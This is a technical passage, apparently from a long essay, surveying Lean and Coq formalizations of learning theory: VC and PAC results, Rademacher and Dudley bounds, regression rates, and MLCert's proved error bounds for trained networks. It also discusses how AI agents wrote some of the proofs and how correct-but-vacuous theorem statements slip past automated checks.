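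The library defines uniform convergence separately from the five parts, proves that it implies PAC learnability, and uses it as a step towards part 1.

What part 1 means depends on the definition of PAC learnable, which in simplified notation is:

```lean
def PACLearnable (C) : Prop :=
  ∃ L mf, ∀ ε δ, 0 < ε → 0 < δ →
    ∀ D, IsProbabilityMeasure D → ∀ c ∈ C,
      (samples D (mf ε δ))
        {xs | error D (L (label c xs)) c ≤ ε} ≥ 1 - δ
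```

Part 1 assumes that the true function c belongs to C, so unlike Krapp and Wirth's theorem, it doesn't cover noisy labels. The learner L may return a function outside C. L has to succeed only at the sample size `mf ε δ`, not at larger ones, but this makes no real difference because a learner can ignore extra examples.

Mathlib assigns every set a number. For a non-measurable set, this number is the outer probability, which can be 1 for both the set and its complement. The last line of the definition could therefore hold for an irregular learner even if the failures also had outer probability 1, which Krapp and Wirth's definition rules out. Gupta's proof uses a measurable event inside the set of good samples, so it may well establish the stronger property, but the statement doesn't include it.

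All five parts of the theorem also assume `MeasurableConceptClass`, a measurability condition on C. Krapp and Wirth's proof that a learnable class has finite VC dimension doesn't need such a condition.

In part 4, the lower limit is only (d − 1)/2 examples, for ε ≤ ¼ and δ ≤ 1/7. The upper limit is the number of examples that the given learner uses. A comment next to the code describes the lower limit as linear in d/ε, but the formula has no ε. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the limit proved in Lean is 50 examples. The comment's formula, (d − 1)/(64ε), would give 157, and the sharper limit it cites from the literature gives 5,000.

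The home page also describes a result as "correcting" Krapp and Wirth. Gupta's paper more carefully calls their condition sufficient. The paper's example is a class that contains, for each number a in some set A, the function that labels only a with 1, along with the function that labels everything 0. Let the true label always be 0, and take one training input x and one input y from the second sample. Some function in the class does worse on y than on x exactly when y is in A and x ≠ y. For some sets A, the pairs (x, y) where this happens don't form a Borel set but still have a well-defined probability. Krapp and Wirth's theorem then doesn't apply, while Gupta's version for noiseless labels does. So their theorem has no error, and the example at most corrects their description of the conditions as minimal.

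### FormalSLT

The second library, FormalSLT, is by Robert Sneiderman. *From Agents to Axioms* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote its proofs under a procedure that treats everything they produce as untrusted. Each agent gets a target theorem and works in its own copy of the code, so it can't disturb the others. It submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the library. Lean has to build the library with the changes, other automatic checks look for unfinished proofs, and an audit prints the axioms behind selected theorems. A proposal that relies on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones can't be merged.

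In May 2026, a run of 61 hours and 39 minutes produced 67 pull requests. Sixty were accepted, and the other seven were closed or superseded. The library then had 412 theorems and lemmas in 20,080 lines.

The library's VC results use finite VC dimension to derive limits on error. They include the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a bound on the gap between training and true error, and a formula for how many examples a learner needs if it minimizes training error. *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Sneiderman, 2026) lists no theorem for the converse, that learnable classes must have finite VC dimension. As of June, the main theorems were about finite classes, for which the converse is trivial because every finite class has finite VC dimension.

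Restricting to finite classes also removes the measurability problem, because the maximum of finitely many measurable quantities is measurable. The bounds are still useful for finite classes. For example, there are at most 2⁶⁴ stumps with 64-bit thresholds, but they produce at most 10,001 labellings of 10,000 examples.

Sneiderman gives explicit constants. By June, most of the high-probability bounds used a sharp version of McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single example can change by much. The sharp version changed the denominator in the exponent from 8B² to 2B², where B bounds the size of the loss, so that step of the proof needs a quarter as many examples for the same confidence.

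### Theorems that pass every check and say little

FormalSLT's checks would reject a proof with a gap, a change that breaks another file, or a false axiom like the one about ‖x‖² in the line search formalization. They don't test whether a theorem is useful. Gupta's library uses only the standard axioms and has no `sorry`, but its documentation shows two ways a correct theorem can be nearly useless.

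The first is a statement weaker than its name. The theorem `sauer_shelah` has this conclusion:

```lean
∃ (bound : ℕ), GrowthFunction X C m ≤ bound
```

This is true of any number, because the bound can be the number itself. The documentation describes `sauer_shelah` as a "legacy statement, trivially true", and the library proves the real lemma under other names. But Gupta's blueprint, which pairs each theorem in prose with its Lean version, links the Sauer–Shelah lemma to `sauer_shelah`. A reader who sees the link and a successful build would reasonably think that Lean had checked the formula printed in the blueprint.

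The second is a hypothesis that nothing satisfies, in `occam_algorithm`, a theorem about learners that fit their training data. In Lean, it requires the learner's function to agree with every example in every sample. Samples are arbitrary lists of labelled inputs, so one of them contains the same input twice, once with label 1 and once with label 0, and no function agrees with both. The theorem therefore applies to no learner, unless there are no inputs at all. It would have been enough to require agreement on samples that some function in the class could have labelled.

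Some mistakes of this kind are found when another proof has to use the faulty statement, but a theorem that no later proof uses doesn't get this check. Gupta's first definition of uniform convergence let the required sample size depend on the distribution. Under that definition, the class of all functions on the natural numbers would have uniform convergence, though its VC dimension is infinite. *Generalization Error, Sample/Query/Label Complexity, ERM*, another page of the library's documentation, records that the mistake made it impossible to prove that uniform convergence implies PAC learnability.

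The no-free-lunch theorem states that every learner fails on some distribution. An early version had a logical mistake. It stated that there is a D such that, if D is a probability distribution, the learner fails on it. Any D that isn't a probability distribution satisfies this. The corrected version states that there is a D that is a probability distribution and on which the learner fails.

Gupta also ran comparator, which can't check whether a statement is the right one. An audit of all 114 theorems in a companion library, *zetesis puremath*, checks whether the definitions agree with the literature and the assumptions are reasonable.

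Unsatisfiable assumptions are easier to guard against, because one can prove in Lean that some example satisfies a given assumption. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) does this for a theorem about problems with more than two labels. Its lower bound relies on a result from the literature that nobody has proved in Lean, so the formalization assumes that result explicitly. Lean checks a small example that satisfies the assumption in one case, and in that case the theorem depends on nothing unproved. I would trust a library of AI-written theorems much more if each theorem came with such an example.

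### VC bounds for neural networks

Neither library's listed results include a bound on the VC dimension of a neural network. Sneiderman's June description of FormalSLT states that the library has no generalization theorem for neural networks. *FormalSLT*, which describes a later version, does not claim to verify a machine learning system end to end.

Pen-and-paper proofs of such bounds exist. Krapp and Wirth give sufficient conditions for PAC learnability that are meant to cover networks with common activations such as ReLU and the sigmoid. In 2019, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian showed that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times W · L · log W, and that some networks come close to this bound.

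A crude bound on a network's VC dimension would be easy to formalize. A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter d points, so a network with 1,000 32-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 32,000. Even a much better bound wouldn't help much in practice. If the VC dimension were only 1,000, the inequality in Gupta's blueprint would require about 8.6 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

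## Rademacher complexity and bounds for infinite classes

VC bounds are based on counting labellings, so they apply to functions that output 0 or 1 but not directly to a real-valued loss such as the squared error. They also depend only on the class and the number of examples, not on which examples are drawn. One consequence, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington, is that the bound can't be better for networks that fit true labels than for networks that fit random labels, because both have the same VC dimension.

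Rademacher complexity applies to real-valued functions and can be calculated from the sample. But it is large for any class that can fit random labels, which includes most deep networks unless their weights are constrained.

### How well a class matches random signs

Let F be a class of real-valued functions and x₁, …, xₙ a sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ, which is 1 or −1. For each function f, the size of (1/n) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)), ignoring its sign, measures how well f matches the coin tosses. The empirical Rademacher complexity R̂ is the best match in the class, averaged over all 2ⁿ patterns of signs. ("Best" means the supremum, since an infinite class may have no single best function.)

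Take two examples and two functions. Let f equal 1 on both examples, and let g equal 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂:

| Signs | Match of f | Match of g | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, + | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, − | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

R̂ is the average of the last column, 0.75. Either function alone would give 0.5. If x₂ had been a point where g also equals 1, the two functions would agree on the whole sample, and R̂ would again be 0.5.

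Many textbooks keep the sign of the match, which lowers the figure in the example from 0.75 to 0.25. Sonoda and colleagues ignore the sign because they bound the generalization gap in both directions. The Rademacher complexity R is the average of R̂ over all samples of size n.

### From random signs to the generalization gap

To apply this to a predictor h, let f give h's loss on an example. The gap for f is the difference between its average over the sample and its true average. Sonoda and colleagues proved in Lean that the largest gap in the class, U, is unlikely to be much more than 2R.

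They first bound the average of U by symmetrization, the device with an imaginary second sample that also appears in the VC proof. The true average of f equals the average of (1/n) · Σ f(x′ᵢ) over all second samples x′₁, …, x′ₙ. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so

average of U ≤ average of sup |(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ))|.

Exchanging xᵢ and x′ᵢ reverses the sign of one difference but doesn't change the right side, because both examples come from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σᵢ without changing the average. The triangle inequality then splits the sum into one part with the xᵢ and another with the x′ᵢ. Each part averages to R, so the average of U is at most 2R.

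It remains to show that U is rarely far above its average. Suppose every f in the class has values between −b and b. Replacing one example can change f's sample average by at most 2b/n, and the same is true for every f, so U also changes by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality covers exactly this situation. If g depends on n independent inputs, and changing input i alone never changes g by more than cᵢ, then

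Pr[ g ≥ average of g + ε ] ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The proof uses the average of g given the inputs seen so far, adding one input at a time. Adding input i changes that average by an amount that lies in a range of width at most cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the corresponding exponential factor by exp(s²cᵢ²/8), and the factors multiply as they did for coin tosses in the first section.

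With every cᵢ equal to 2b/n, the sum of squares is 4b²/n, and the result is

Pr[ U ≥ 2R + ε ] ≤ exp(−ε²n / (2b²)).

R is an average over the unknown distribution, so nobody can compute it exactly. But R̂ also changes by at most 2b/n when one example changes, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is close to R with high probability. The gap is then at most 2R̂ + 3ε, and the probability that this bound fails is at most twice what it was before. Every term in the bound is known once the sample is known. Sonoda and colleagues' library now has theorems for the observed sample, according to the page *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

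### A linear predictor with 10,000 examples

Consider the functions f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most W and every input has length at most X. For a given pattern of signs, the best w points in the direction of the sum of the σᵢxᵢ, so the best match is W/n times the length of that sum. *Mathematics of Data Science* bounds this by squaring the length, which gives a term σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) for every pair of examples. If i and j differ, σᵢσⱼ is 1 or −1 equally often and the term averages to zero. Only the n squared lengths remain, and they add up to at most nX². Therefore

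R̂ ≤ XW/√n.

For W = X = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.01. All outputs lie between −1 and 1, so b = 1, and 95% confidence requires ε = 0.0245. With that confidence, no predictor in the class has a gap above 2 · 0.01 + 0.0245, or about 0.045. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, whereas the VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with that number.

Here f is the predictor itself, so the theorem compares its average output on the sample with its average output on the distribution, rather than comparing errors. Talagrand's contraction lemma extends the bound to losses. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the prediction, applying it to the class multiplies the Rademacher complexity (defined without absolute values) by at most L. For the loss |w·x − y| with labels between −1 and 1, L is 1, so on paper the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most the same 0.045.

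According to Reservoir, the library's contraction theorem covers only finite classes, and the extension to wider ones is still planned. The extension looks easy for a fixed sample of n points, because there are only 2ⁿ sign patterns, and choosing one nearly optimal function for each gives a finite class with nearly the same complexity.

### Suprema that may not be measurable

The proof averages U, but as in the VC proof, U may not be measurable if the class is uncountable. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a simple example of a non-measurable supremum. Each member of an uncountable set has a coin that shows 0 or 1. The supremum of the coins is 0 only if every coin shows 0. But any event in the usual σ-algebra for this experiment depends on at most countably many coins, so "every coin shows 0" isn't one of its events and the supremum isn't measurable.

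A supremum over a countable class causes no trouble. It is at most c exactly when every member is at most c, and a countable intersection of measurable sets is measurable. Sonoda and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for countable classes and then reduce larger classes to countable ones. In simplified notation, with `U` and `R` as above, the final theorem is:

```lean
theorem tail_bound_separable
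    [SeparableSpace ι] [FirstCountableTopology ι]
    (f : ι → Z → ℝ)
    (meas : ∀ i, Measurable (f i))
    (bdd  : ∀ i z, |f i z| ≤ b)
    (cont : ∀ z, Continuous (fun i => f i z))
    (hε : 0 ≤ ε) :
  (samples D n) {S | 2 * R n f D + ε ≤ U n f D S}
    ≤ exp (-ε^2 * n / (2 * b^2))
```

The index `i` stands for the weights and `ι` for the space of all weights. `ι` is separable if it has a countable dense subset, meaning a countable subset with points arbitrarily close to every point of `ι`, as the fractions are in the real numbers. If the gap changes continuously with the weights, its supremum over the dense subset equals its supremum over all of `ι`.

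Each function's gap has two parts, the sample average and the true average. The sample average is continuous because it is a finite sum of continuous terms. The true average is an integral, and it is continuous by the dominated convergence theorem, under which the averages of functions converge if the functions converge at every point and stay below a fixed bound. This theorem is about sequences, and first-countability makes checking sequences enough to establish continuity.

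Without it, functions that are close to each other can have very different true averages. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the functions that are 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere, together with the constant function 1. Call two functions close if they agree on a long list of points. For any finite list, the function that is 1 on exactly those points agrees there with the constant function, but its true average is 0 and the constant's is 1.

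For linear predictors the conditions are easy to check, because w·x changes continuously with w and lists of real numbers form a separable, first-countable space. They are harder to check for classifiers. A decision stump's label for x jumps when the threshold passes x, so stumps fail the continuity condition under the usual topology, but the theorem allows a different choice of topology. If thresholds count as close to t only when they lie at t or slightly above it, the label of every x is continuous in the threshold. The rational numbers are still dense and the space is still first-countable, so the theorem applies to stumps.

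For classes with labels 0 and 1, the weaker measurability condition that Gupta used in the noiseless VC proof is another option. It holds whenever the functions depend on their parameters Borel measurably, even if not continuously.

### Covering numbers and chaining

Linear predictors have a formula for the best match, but most classes don't. The usual alternative is to approximate the class by finitely many functions. For a set with a distance, the covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set. The interval from 0 to 1 needs five balls of radius 0.1 and 50 of radius 0.01. In their Lean project AI4SLT, Zhang and colleagues proved that N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)ʳ for a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. With r = 10 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.7 × 10¹³, but the bounds for infinite classes use its logarithm, which is only about 30.

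The simplest method is to pick one radius ε, replace each function with the centre of a ball that contains it, and apply a finite-class bound to the centres. A smaller radius reduces the approximation error but increases the number of centres needed, N(ε). For functions from an interval to [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant 1, ln N(ε) grows like 1/ε, and the best radius gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/3). Chaining combines all the radii and improves the rate to 1/√n.

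Dudley's theorem states the result for a sub-Gaussian process, a family of random quantities X_t, one for each t in s. The differences X_s − X_t must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ · d(s, t). More exactly, for every number l,

average of exp(l(X_s − X_t)) ≤ exp(l²σ²d(s, t)²/2).

For Rademacher complexity, t is a function f, X_f is (1/√n) · Σ σᵢf(xᵢ), and the distance between two functions is their root-mean-square difference on the sample. With these choices, σ is 1.

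Let D be at least the diameter of s. Chaining covers s with finite nets T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where every point of s lies within D/2ᵏ of the net T_k. A chain starts at a point u in the finest net and moves to the nearest point of the next coarser net, repeating this until it reaches T₀. This writes X_u as a sum of small differences. The two points in the difference between levels k and k + 1 are at most D/2ᵏ apart. There are at most as many such differences as points in T_{k+1}, because the finer point determines the coarser one.

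The average of the largest of N sub-Gaussian quantities with standard deviation v is at most v√(2 ln N). It grows so slowly with N that having many points in the fine nets costs little, since the steps there are short. Adding up the levels gives a sum of terms (D/2ᵏ) · √ln N(D/2ᵏ). Each term is at most twice the area under the curve √ln N(ε) between two successive radii, so the sum becomes an integral:

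average of sup X_t ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫ √ln N(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to D.

Zhang and colleagues describe their proof as the first of this theorem for sub-Gaussian processes in Lean 4. Some books choose the point in each net directly from the original point u, which allows steps of up to 1.5 · D/2ᵏ. Choosing each coarser point from the finer one, as above, removes the factor 1.5.

The constant in the theorem's bound is still large. For example, let X_t = tZ for t between 0 and 1, where Z is a standard normal random variable. The supremum is Z if Z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean is about 0.4, while the theorem's bound is about 9. Dudley's integral is more useful for finding how fast an error shrinks than for estimating its size.

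Sonoda and colleagues' library also contains a Dudley bound and applies it to finite classes and to families with one Lipschitz parameter. The current version of *FormalSLT* has entropy-integral bounds too, which its first release lacked.

### A limit that needs a nonnegative function

The argument so far covers finite nets. To reach the whole set, the proof lets the nets become finer and uses Fatou's lemma, which states that

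average of (lim inf Z_k) ≤ lim inf (average of Z_k)

for nonnegative random quantities Z_k. (The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) Without that condition the inequality can be false. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Z_k be −k if x < 1/k and 0 otherwise. For every x above 0, Z_k is eventually 0, so the left side is 0. But every Z_k has average −1.

In Dudley's theorem, the random quantity Y_k is the largest X_u for u in the k-th net, and it can be negative. Zhang and colleagues fix a point t₀ where X is always 0 and take the point of each net nearest to t₀. Let g be the infimum of X over these points. The k-th net contains one of them, so Y_k − g is never negative and Fatou's lemma applies to it. The average of g then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels.

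The last step goes from a countable dense sequence to the uncountable set s, and again uses continuity.

Textbooks also tend to leave out integrability, the condition that the averages exist. Lean gives the integral of a non-integrable function the value 0, so without this condition a theorem could state a bound on an average that doesn't exist. In the regression theorem below, Zhang and colleagues had to assume that the set of functions at a certain distance from the true one isn't empty, because the proof takes a supremum over that set.

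### Regression with normal noise

Zhang and colleagues applied their library to regression. The data are yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where f* is the unknown true function, σ is the noise level and the wᵢ are independent standard normal random variables. Least squares picks the function f̂ in the class that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the data. The theorems bound the prediction error, the average of (f̂(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))² over the n inputs in the sample. Bounding the error on new inputs requires a further theorem.

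McDiarmid's inequality doesn't suit this problem because normal noise has no upper limit, so changing one wᵢ can change the result by any amount. Gaussian Lipschitz concentration replaces it. If f has Lipschitz constant L and X is a list of independent standard normal numbers, then

Pr[ |f(X) − average of f(X)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)),

however long the list is. For example, the length of X has Lipschitz constant 1. With 10,000 entries the length is typically about 100, and the probability that it differs from its average by 3 or more is at most 2.2%.

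The Lean proof of this theorem is a long chain. It begins with an inequality for coin tosses that limits the entropy of a function by how much the function changes when one coin flips. The sum of many coin tosses approaches a normal distribution, which turns this into the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality:

Ent(f²) ≤ 2 · average of ‖∇f‖²,

where Ent(h) is the average of h ln h minus the value of h ln h at h's average. Putting exp(λf/2) in place of f gives a limit on the average of exp(λf), and the rest works as in Hoeffding's inequality. A Lipschitz function can have corners, as ReLU does, so the proof first smooths it by averaging over a small neighbourhood of each point.

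The other new idea is localization. Sonoda and colleagues' theorem controls the gap for every function in the class, including ones that least squares would never choose. Zhang and colleagues look only at functions within a distance δ of f*. Let G(δ) be the average of the best match between the noise and a difference f − f* of size at most δ. The critical radius is the smallest δ for which

G(δ)/δ ≤ δ/(2σ).

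For linear functions whose inputs span r dimensions, G(δ) is at most δ√(r/n), so δ = 2σ√(r/n) satisfies the inequality. Zhang and colleagues' general theorem then gives a prediction error of at most 64σ²r/n, except with probability exp(−2r). The average error of least squares is exactly σ²r/n, so a better bound could only reduce the constant 64. With σ = 1, r = 10 and n = 10,000, the average error is 0.001.

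The Lean theorem for linear regression, `linear_minimax_rate_rank`, is weaker than this. Its conclusion is that there are positive constants C₁ and C₂ for which the error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r). But the statement introduces C₁ and C₂ after n, the inputs, the noise level and the estimator, so the constants may depend on all of them. Any estimator then satisfies the conclusion, because one can choose C₁ large enough that the error stays below the bound at least half the time, and C₂ small enough that the required probability is at most a half. Moving "there are C₁ and C₂" to the front of the statement would fix this, and the calculation above shows that 64 and 2 would work.

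In sparse regression there can be more weights than examples, but their absolute values must add up to at most B. The covering number (1 + 2/ε)ʳ would be far too large, so the proof uses a probabilistic argument by Bernard Maurey. With d weights, each vector of predictions is a weighted average of 2d + 1 basic vectors. Drawing k of these at random and averaging them gives a vector whose squared distance from the target is, on average, at most B²/k, so some draw must be at least that close. The possible draws therefore form a net of at most (2d + 1)ᵏ points, where k is B²/ε² rounded up. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100 even if d is a million. The resulting error shrinks like B√(ln d / n), so increasing d from a thousand to a million multiplies it by only 1.4.

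### What people did and what the AI did

Zhang and colleagues' project has about 30,000 lines and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about 500 hours of supervised work. People chose the proof strategies and split the theorems into lemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote the Lean proofs. They sorted the results by how much help the model needed:

| Who did what | Share |
|---|---|
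| AI proved it alone | about 15% |
| AI filled in a person's sketch | about 30% |
| AI formalized a complete proof in words | about 40% |
| a person had to intervene | about 15% |

The agent failed about 70% of the time when given loose instructions. Written task files reduced first-attempt failures to about 15%. Each file contained the exact Lean statement, the names of useful lemmas, a detailed plan and limits on what the agent could change. Retrying a failed task with the same file almost never worked. One task, extending the logarithmic Sobolev inequality to more functions, took four versions of the file. The first called for "a Fatou-type argument", but t ln t is negative between 0 and 1, so Fatou's lemma didn't apply. The agent succeeded once the file included a step to shift the function first.

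In three cases the agent was trying to prove a false statement. One statement falsely assumed a limit on how fast the covering number grows when the radius halves. If a thousand points are each at distance 1 from all the others, one ball of radius 0.8 can cover them all, but covering them with balls of radius 0.4 takes a thousand. The agent kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person found a counterexample. Checks for `sorry`, like the ones FormalSLT runs, would have kept these statements out of a library but would not have shown why they had no proof.

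Zhang and colleagues write that they built all the infrastructure from scratch, but the paths in their task files begin with FoML, which is also the name of Sonoda and colleagues' library.

### Networks with several layers

The theorem for separable classes applies to a ReLU network of any depth with bounded weights and inputs, because the output depends continuously on the weights, which are a list of real numbers. But the theorem's limit is 2R + ε, so using it requires a bound on R for that network. None of the results listed for Sonoda and colleagues' library, Zhang and colleagues' library or FormalSLT bounds R for more than one layer. The plans listed on Reservoir for Sonoda and colleagues' library include covering numbers for networks with bounded weights.

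Pen-and-paper proofs of such bounds have existed for years. One kind of proof removes the network's layers one at a time. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most W, a weighted sum of neurons matches random signs at most W times as well as the best single neuron. Removing the ReLU by contraction introduces a factor of 2, because this version ignores the sign of the match. Each layer therefore multiplies the complexity bound by 2W. With W = 1, ten layers raise the bound from the linear predictor's 0.01 to about 10, although the network's output never exceeds 1.

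Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, avoid the factor of 2 per layer. Their bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses an estimate by Golowich that also depends on the size of the weights and holds for every sample. A formal version of the layer-by-layer proof would need contraction for infinite classes and an induction over layers, and both seem feasible.

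In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) proved in Lean that, for a two-layer network, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives the training error to zero exponentially fast, with high probability over the starting weights. The theorem covers smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. It requires an extremely wide network, which Zhu calculates as at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples. The theorem does not bound the error on new data.

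## Proved error bounds for networks that were actually trained

The libraries in the last two sections prove bounds for whole classes of functions. MLCert, a Coq system that Bagnall and Stewart (2019) presented in *Certifying the True Error*, applies a proved bound to networks trained in TensorFlow and gets a numerical error bound for each. It uses the simplest bound, the one for finite classes from the first section. None of the Lean libraries described above lists a comparable result.

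### Training as a program that can fail

MLCert writes the whole experiment as a short random program. In simplified notation:

```coq
Definition experiment D m eps :=
  T <- sample m D;
  p <- ret (oracle m T);
  observe (gap_above D eps) (p, T).
```

The first line draws a training set T of m independent examples from the distribution D. The second passes T to the function `oracle`, which returns weights. The third keeps only the runs in which training accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε.

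As with Certigrad's `E`, the meaning of such a program is a rule for averaging any function f over all runs, except that runs discarded by `observe` count as zero. If f is always 1, the result is the probability of a bad run. Inputs are arrays of 32-bit numbers, so there are finitely many possible training sets and the average is an ordinary sum. MLCert therefore avoids the measurability conditions that took so much work in the stump and VC proofs.

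The theorem is that for every D, every m > 0 and every ε > 0, the probability of a bad run is at most

|Params| · exp(−2ε²m),

where |Params| is the number of possible settings of the weights. It assumes nothing about `oracle` except the type of its output, so Bagnall and Stewart could put TensorFlow in its place without verifying any of TensorFlow's code. If TensorFlow computed a wrong gradient, the training accuracy would probably suffer, but the bound would still hold. TensorFlow's random starting weights do no harm either, because the bound covers every setting of the weights at once.

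A second theorem covers accuracy on a separate test set. Its bound does not include the factor |Params|, because the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples.

### 7,940 weights and 240,000 digits

The experiment used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 240,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing. The network has 784 inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons and ten outputs, which makes 7,940 weights. Bagnall and Stewart trained one version with 16-bit weights and another with 2-bit weights, each of which can take only four values. Each layer also has a shift and a scale, two 16-bit numbers that spread the four values over a useful range.

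A Python script copies the trained weights into a Coq file and generates a theorem for that network. For the 2-bit version, the right side of the theorem is

2^(4·16 + 784·10·2 + 10·10·2) · exp(−2ε²m).

The exponent is 15,944, the number of bits needed to write down the shifts, the scales and the weights. Bagnall and Stewart wanted a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Setting the formula equal to that and solving for ε gives

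ε = √((15,944 · ln 2 + ln 10⁹) / (2 · 240,000)) = √(11,072 / 480,000) = 0.152.

Subtracting this from the training accuracy of 92.5% leaves 77%:

| Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

Guessing would get about 10% right, so all four guarantees are informative. In the training-data column, the worse network has the better guarantee because its weights take up an eighth of the space. The extreme confidence level barely loosens the guarantee, since it accounts for only 21 of the 11,072 in the numerator, and 95% confidence would still give 0.152.

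The test set gives a much smaller margin, 1.6 points. Moving its 40,000 images into the training set would lower the training margin only from 15.2 points to 14.1. To reach 1.6 points from training data alone, the 2-bit network would need about 21 million images. Bagnall and Stewart argue for the training bound on the grounds that data can be scarce, and that researchers who keep adjusting a network to the same test set destroy the independence that the test bound requires. They also suggest using proved bounds as specifications inside larger verified systems, such as a car's brake controller.

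Both theorems assume that the examples are independent and that the true accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second assumption is harmless, since training accuracy can't exceed a true accuracy of 1. MLCert also takes two inequalities as axioms: Gibbs' inequality, that KL divergence is never negative, and Pinsker's inequality, which gives a lower bound on KL divergence based on the distance between the two distributions. Other axioms describe vectors, floating-point numbers and how many values these types have. I would check the counting axioms first, because |Params| depends on them. If one of them gave a 2-bit weight two possible values instead of four, the exponent would drop by half and Coq would accept the smaller margin.

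Coq checks the formula, but unverified code feeds images to the network and a Python script averages the results, so the 77% figure isn't itself a Coq theorem.

### What a billion weights would need

The formula gives a gap below 1 only if the number of examples exceeds the number of bits times ½ ln 2, which is about 5.5 examples per 16-bit weight. A network with a billion such weights would need 5.5 billion independent examples before the bound excluded anything, and 550 billion for a gap of ten percentage points.

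The formula gives no useful bound for modern language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the most efficient use of computing power at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. But the formula can't count each token as a separate example, because neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent. Whole documents come closer to being independent, and these models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Even with 100 weights per document, the formula would allow a gap of about 23, when no gap can exceed 1.

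### Can any uniform bound work for deep networks?

A better formula for the same class might not help. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and three colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. The networks still learned to reproduce essentially all of the training labels, although their accuracy on new images could be no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same networks do well on new images. As noted in the last section, VC dimension is the same in both cases, and Rademacher complexity is large for any class that can fit random labels, so neither kind of bound can distinguish the two cases.

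The usual response is to prove a bound for a smaller class of networks, such as those with small weights or those that training tends to produce. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that even this can fail. A simplified version of their example is small enough to work through.

Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of a signal, 0.07·y, and a list z of 10,000 independent normal numbers with standard deviation 0.01, which are pure noise. The list z has length close to 1. A linear learner sees 100 examples and sets its weights to the sum of label times input. It labels an input correctly if y · (w·x) is positive. The signal contributes about 0.5 to this quantity, and the noise contributes:

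- on a new example, a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, so the learner errs about once in a few million cases
- on a training example, about 1 on top of that, because the example's own noise is part of the weights.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set S gives a new set, S′. Normal noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a sample as S. But each example's own noise now contributes −1, which brings the total to about −0.5, so the learner trained on S mislabels every example in S′.

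A uniform bound must hold for every function in the class on a typical sample. S′ is typical, and any class that contains the learner's typical outputs contains the function trained on S. That function's true error is almost zero but its error on S′ is 100%, so no uniform bound for this learner can be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a wide ReLU network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart.

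There have been two main replies. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2020) proposed applying uniform convergence bounds to a simpler function close to the learned one. In the example, deleting the noise weights leaves only two possible classifiers, one for each sign of the signal's weight, so the finite-class bound is tight, and the learned classifier disagrees with the simplified one on very few new inputs. Frederic Koehler and three colleagues (2021) kept uniform convergence but restricted it to functions that fit the sample perfectly. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every point in S′, so the bound needn't cover that classifier when S′ is the sample. Both papers worked out their ideas for linear models, so the question remains open for deep networks.

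### Charging each network for its own length

A different repair changes how the proof divides the failure probability δ. The finite-class proof gives every function an equal share. Suppose instead that we choose, before seeing any data, a share P(h) for each function, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. If the bad event for h has probability at most δ · P(h), the probability of any bad event is still at most δ. With probability 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

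true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

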